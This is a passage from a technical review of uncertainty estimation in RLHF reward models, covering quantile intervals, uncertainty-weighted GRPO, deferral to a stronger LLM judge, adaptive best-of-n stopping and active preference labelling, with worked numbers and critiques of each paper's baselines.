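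With enough labelled cases, the evaluator can fix this by tuning the threshold on the stated certainty, which would fall between 0.85 and 0.92. That threshold works only for the prices and the kind of cases used in tuning, whereas calibrated probabilities let a developer change the price without new labels. Ordering alone is also enough when the review budget is fixed. If people can review 200 cases a day, the system can send them the 200 most doubtful.

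The curve needs two comparisons. Ordering the pairs at random gives a flat line at overall accuracy. Ordering them by the gap between their mean scores shows what an ordinary reward model could achieve. Lou and colleagues left out this second comparison when they filtered pairs by URM's spread.

### Accuracy on the most confident half

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures one point on a similar curve, using prediction error instead of accuracy. Its reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of a response's rating and uses the median as the reward. For each response in a held-out calibration set, the researchers start with the narrowest block of adjacent gaps between quantiles and count how many gaps are needed to cover the actual rating. They then use the count that is sufficient for 90% of these responses to set the interval for every new response.

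The researchers tested the model on helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content. They compared it with twelve other uncertainty methods, including dropout, ensembles and several conformal methods. For each method, they ranked the test responses by its uncertainty estimates and measured its squared error on the least uncertain half. They scored a model without uncertainty estimates on a random half.

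| Dataset | No uncertainty, random half | Deep ensemble | Best of the twelve | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The new model has the lowest error on all three datasets, but its lead on HelpSteer is small and has no confidence interval. The errors also depend on how good a method's predictions are overall, how well it finds its own mistakes, and how easy its chosen half is to predict. The paper's $R^2$ values, which give the share of the variation in ratings that a method explains, help show how easy the chosen half is. Dividing the squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the ratings in that half. On UltraFeedback this is about 1.9 for the new model and 3.4 for the random half, so part of the drop in error comes from choosing responses whose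 ratings differ less. The new model's $R^2$ is still higher, at 0.794 against 0.563. An evaluator could isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimates by giving every method the same predictions and letting only the ranking by confidence differ.

The paper also proposes using the intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and expresses each reward as its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. The new version replaces this number with

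$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $\mu$ is the group's mean, $\sigma_i^2$ is a noise variance computed from the interval's width, and $\sigma_s^2$ is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. In the paper's example, a helpful response gets a reward of 8 and a padded one gets 20. The mean of the group of four is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the helpful response −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for the other three, the new formula reduces +1.66 to about +0.40. But the mean is still 9, so the helpful response remains below it and moves from −0.15 to about −0.22. The formula weakens the push towards the padded answer without removing the penalty on the good one.

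The paper also seems to overestimate the noise by a factor of two when it converts from interval width. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for a bell curve, 1.645 standard deviations is half the width.

Whether this weighting helps in training is unknown. The abstract lists less reward hacking and better alignment among the findings, but the experiments cover only reward prediction, and the limitations paragraph leaves broader tests of RLHF to future work.

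### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The evidence on deferral is better. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model that takes two responses at once and predicts the difference in reward. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2. The model's uncertainty estimate has a minimum of 1 and, much as in the Bayesian head, grows as a pair's features move away from those of the training pairs. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the model's prediction with a judgment from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

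The control was well chosen. For every threshold, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table adds the number of extra correct verdicts per 100 judge calls and the total cost per pair if an error costs 1 and a call costs 0.1. (Both are approximate, because the reported accuracies weight each benchmark category equally.)

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Extra correct per 100 calls (uncertain, random) | Total cost, uncertain pairs sent |
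|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | n/a | 0.127 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 21, 2 | 0.117 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 10, 4 | 0.127 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 5, 5 | 0.177 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | n/a | 0.320 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 34, 19 | 0.295 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 32, 21 | 0.225 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 20, 20 | 0.219 |

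At these prices, 100 calls to the judge must produce ten extra correct verdicts to cover their cost. On RewardBench, random routing never achieves this, but routing the most uncertain tenth of pairs gains about twice what it costs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a model, the preference model is so much weaker than the judge that sending the judge every pair costs slightly less than using uncertainty to choose which pairs to send. At these prices, the uncertainty estimates are therefore useful only on RewardBench.

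On the chat section of RewardBench, the preference model alone was right on 95.8% of pairs and the judge alone on 95.5%, but combining them reached 98.3% at the lowest threshold. The two make different mistakes, and the uncertainty estimate helps choose between them. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but sending it 274 uncertain RewardBench pairs took 245 seconds in total and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending it 719 random pairs took 361 seconds and gave 88.2%.

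Beating random routing is a fairly low bar. A harder baseline would be to send the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward, which any preference model can provide. Xu and colleagues argue against this signal because a small difference may mean that people disagree, in which case a judge can't help much, but this should be tested. Routing pairs by subject would be another useful control, since the judge's advantage on RM-Bench was largest in mathematics and code. The thresholds (1.30 to 1.45) aren't probabilities of error, so a developer can't calculate the right one from the price of a judge call and has to tune it on labelled pairs.

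Xu and colleagues then trained policies with the combined system. They compared four responses per prompt on about 20,000 prompts. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, gave these win rates:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

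Uncertainty-based routing scores higher each time. But the policy trained with a random 6.4% of pairs sent to a better judge scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained with no judge. That drop is probably due to chance, in which case gains of 1 or 2 points may be too. Several training runs per setting would show whether they are. On MT-Bench, another test of open-ended responses, the best random policy and the best uncertainty-routed policy tied at 7.71 out of 10.

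### Stopping when another draw is not worth its cost

Adaptive best-of-n draws responses until the next one isn't expected to repay its cost. Jacobson and colleagues give a neat formula for the expected gain. It uses their conversion of each reward into the probability $u$ of beating a fresh response, which makes the value of a fresh response uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the best response so far has value $u$, drawing $N$ more raises the best value by an average of

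$$\mathrm{EI}(u,N) = \frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For a single draw this is $(1-u)^2/2$. With $u = 0.9$, one more draw is worth 0.005 and ten more are worth 0.038. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.002, the ten draws are worth more than their total penalty of 0.020. At $u = 0.95$, ten draws are worth only 0.011, so the system should not take them.

Delay also counts against drawing more samples when a user is waiting. The method times the first batch and uses that to predict how long a second would take. At $u = 0.9$, the second batch is still worth drawing if the penalty for waiting for its ten draws would be 0.01, but not if the first batch was slow and the penalty would be 0.03.

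In practice the system has to estimate $u$ from the first batch. Jacobson and colleagues found that a simple estimate is too high, which makes the system stop too soon. Their correction predicts a whole distribution for $u$ and averages the formula over it. They tested it in simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, using 960 stored rewards per prompt. Their method matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer draws. Knowing $u$ exactly would have reduced draws by 25%. When the penalty for waiting was high and time grew in proportion to batch size, the method reduced the combined penalty for draws and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured time. When the waiting penalty was equally high but batch size didn't affect time, there was no reduction.

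The uncertainty here concerns scores not yet drawn, not errors in the reward model. The simulations measure quality by the reward model's own ranking, so a reward model that overrates long answers would look just as good as one that doesn't. Consulting a judge can reduce this kind of error, but more draws can't.

If draws come one at a time and each subtracts 0.002 from the payoff, the rule is to stop once $u$ exceeds about 0.937. Since $u$ has the same scale for every prompt, this takes 16 draws on average, whether the responses to a prompt differ a lot or hardly at all. The number of draws therefore varies with luck in the early draws but not with how much a user stands to gain.

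To test uncertainty about true quality, an evaluator would use the same stored responses but also measure their quality. In the earlier example with equal noise in quality and error, each point of score gained brings only half a point of quality, so a system that counts score gains in full will draw too many responses. In the example where a tenth of responses had very unreliable scores, such a system could even keep drawing as its pick got worse. The evaluator would compare that system's rule with one that stops when the expected gain in true quality, given each response's score and spread, falls below the cost of another draw. A fixed n with the same average number of draws is the natural control, and the evaluator would report true quality minus the cost of the draws.

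### Buying labels as a further test

If an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is good, new labels should help most where it is high. An evaluator can test this by labeling the comparisons with the highest uncertainty, training the reward model on them, and comparing it with a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen comparisons.

The signal must separate a lack of knowledge from disagreement between people. One standard choice is information gain, which for an ensemble is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. In the earlier example with four copies of a reward model, the gain is zero for the pair on which all four predict 0.5 and 0.53 bits for the pair on which they split between 0.9 and 0.1. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses this measure to compare Bayesian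 methods on simulated control tasks. The design also suits language models, because when the rule for choosing labels is fixed, differences in the results come from the uncertainty estimates.

The first careful test with a language model was negative. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) labelled 4,096 comparisons between summaries from a pool of about 93,000. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one that looked most informative. They judged this in three ways: by how much the ensemble disagreed, by how unconfident the model was, and by how highly a randomly chosen ensemble member scored the comparison. None of these did significantly better than random choice over five training runs.

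To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew. The correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36, although the ensemble's overall probabilities on the human data were well calibrated. They suspect that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

Later results are mixed. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that ensemble-like uncertainty reached high performance with far fewer queries. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues went much further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Their projected thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

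The tenfold gain doesn't all come from uncertainty. The ordinary method collected every label from the starting policy, while the new one updated both models after each batch of 64 prompts. The new method also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which stops performance from collapsing. A fair estimate of uncertainty's contribution has to come from comparing the new method with the team's other baseline, which also updates continuously and uses the constant but doesn't estimate uncertainty. A larger reward model simulated the raters, supplying the labels and then judging the policies.

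*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared several rules for using the same kind of uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble of small heads scored them with upper and lower bounds, and a rule picked two for a language-model judge to compare. Suppose four responses have rewards of 3.0 ± 0.2, 0.0 ± 0.2, 1.4 ± 0.9 and 1.5 ± 0.9. A rule called InfoMax picks the last two, because the preference between them is the most uncertain. DeltaUCB, one of the rules the paper introduces, picks the first two, because the gap between them could be the largest.

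Melikidze and colleagues report that their gap-seeking rules consistently beat existing rules, including InfoMax, and matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as a sixth of the labels. The most uncertain comparisons were therefore not the most useful for training. A useful further test would compare the gap-seeking rules with one that picks the largest gap in mean reward and ignores the bounds. If that rule did equally well, the uncertainty would have contributed nothing.

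In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to confirming the 2022 result. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preference pairs, collecting new pairs from the current policy during training. Choosing pairs actively gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. One exception was a small Gemma model trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge because some runs collapsed, whereas with active choice it barely changed. But their rule selects prompts on which the policy's output is unpredictable, then pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the policy. It never uses a reward model's reported uncertainty, so the result supports random choice as a strong baseline more than it counts against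 uncertainty-aware reward models.

The ranking of methods can also change with the number of labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that uncertainty sampling lagged behind the paper's own method at first but nearly caught up later, while another common method started well and then stalled. An evaluator should therefore report the whole curve of quality against number of labels, include random selection on the same plot, and train several times with each method. The cost of a label matters as well. Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison takes five minutes of a person's time, in which case even a slow selection rule can be worth using if it saves a fifth of the labels. With a cheap language-model judge, it may be better to label more pairs at random.
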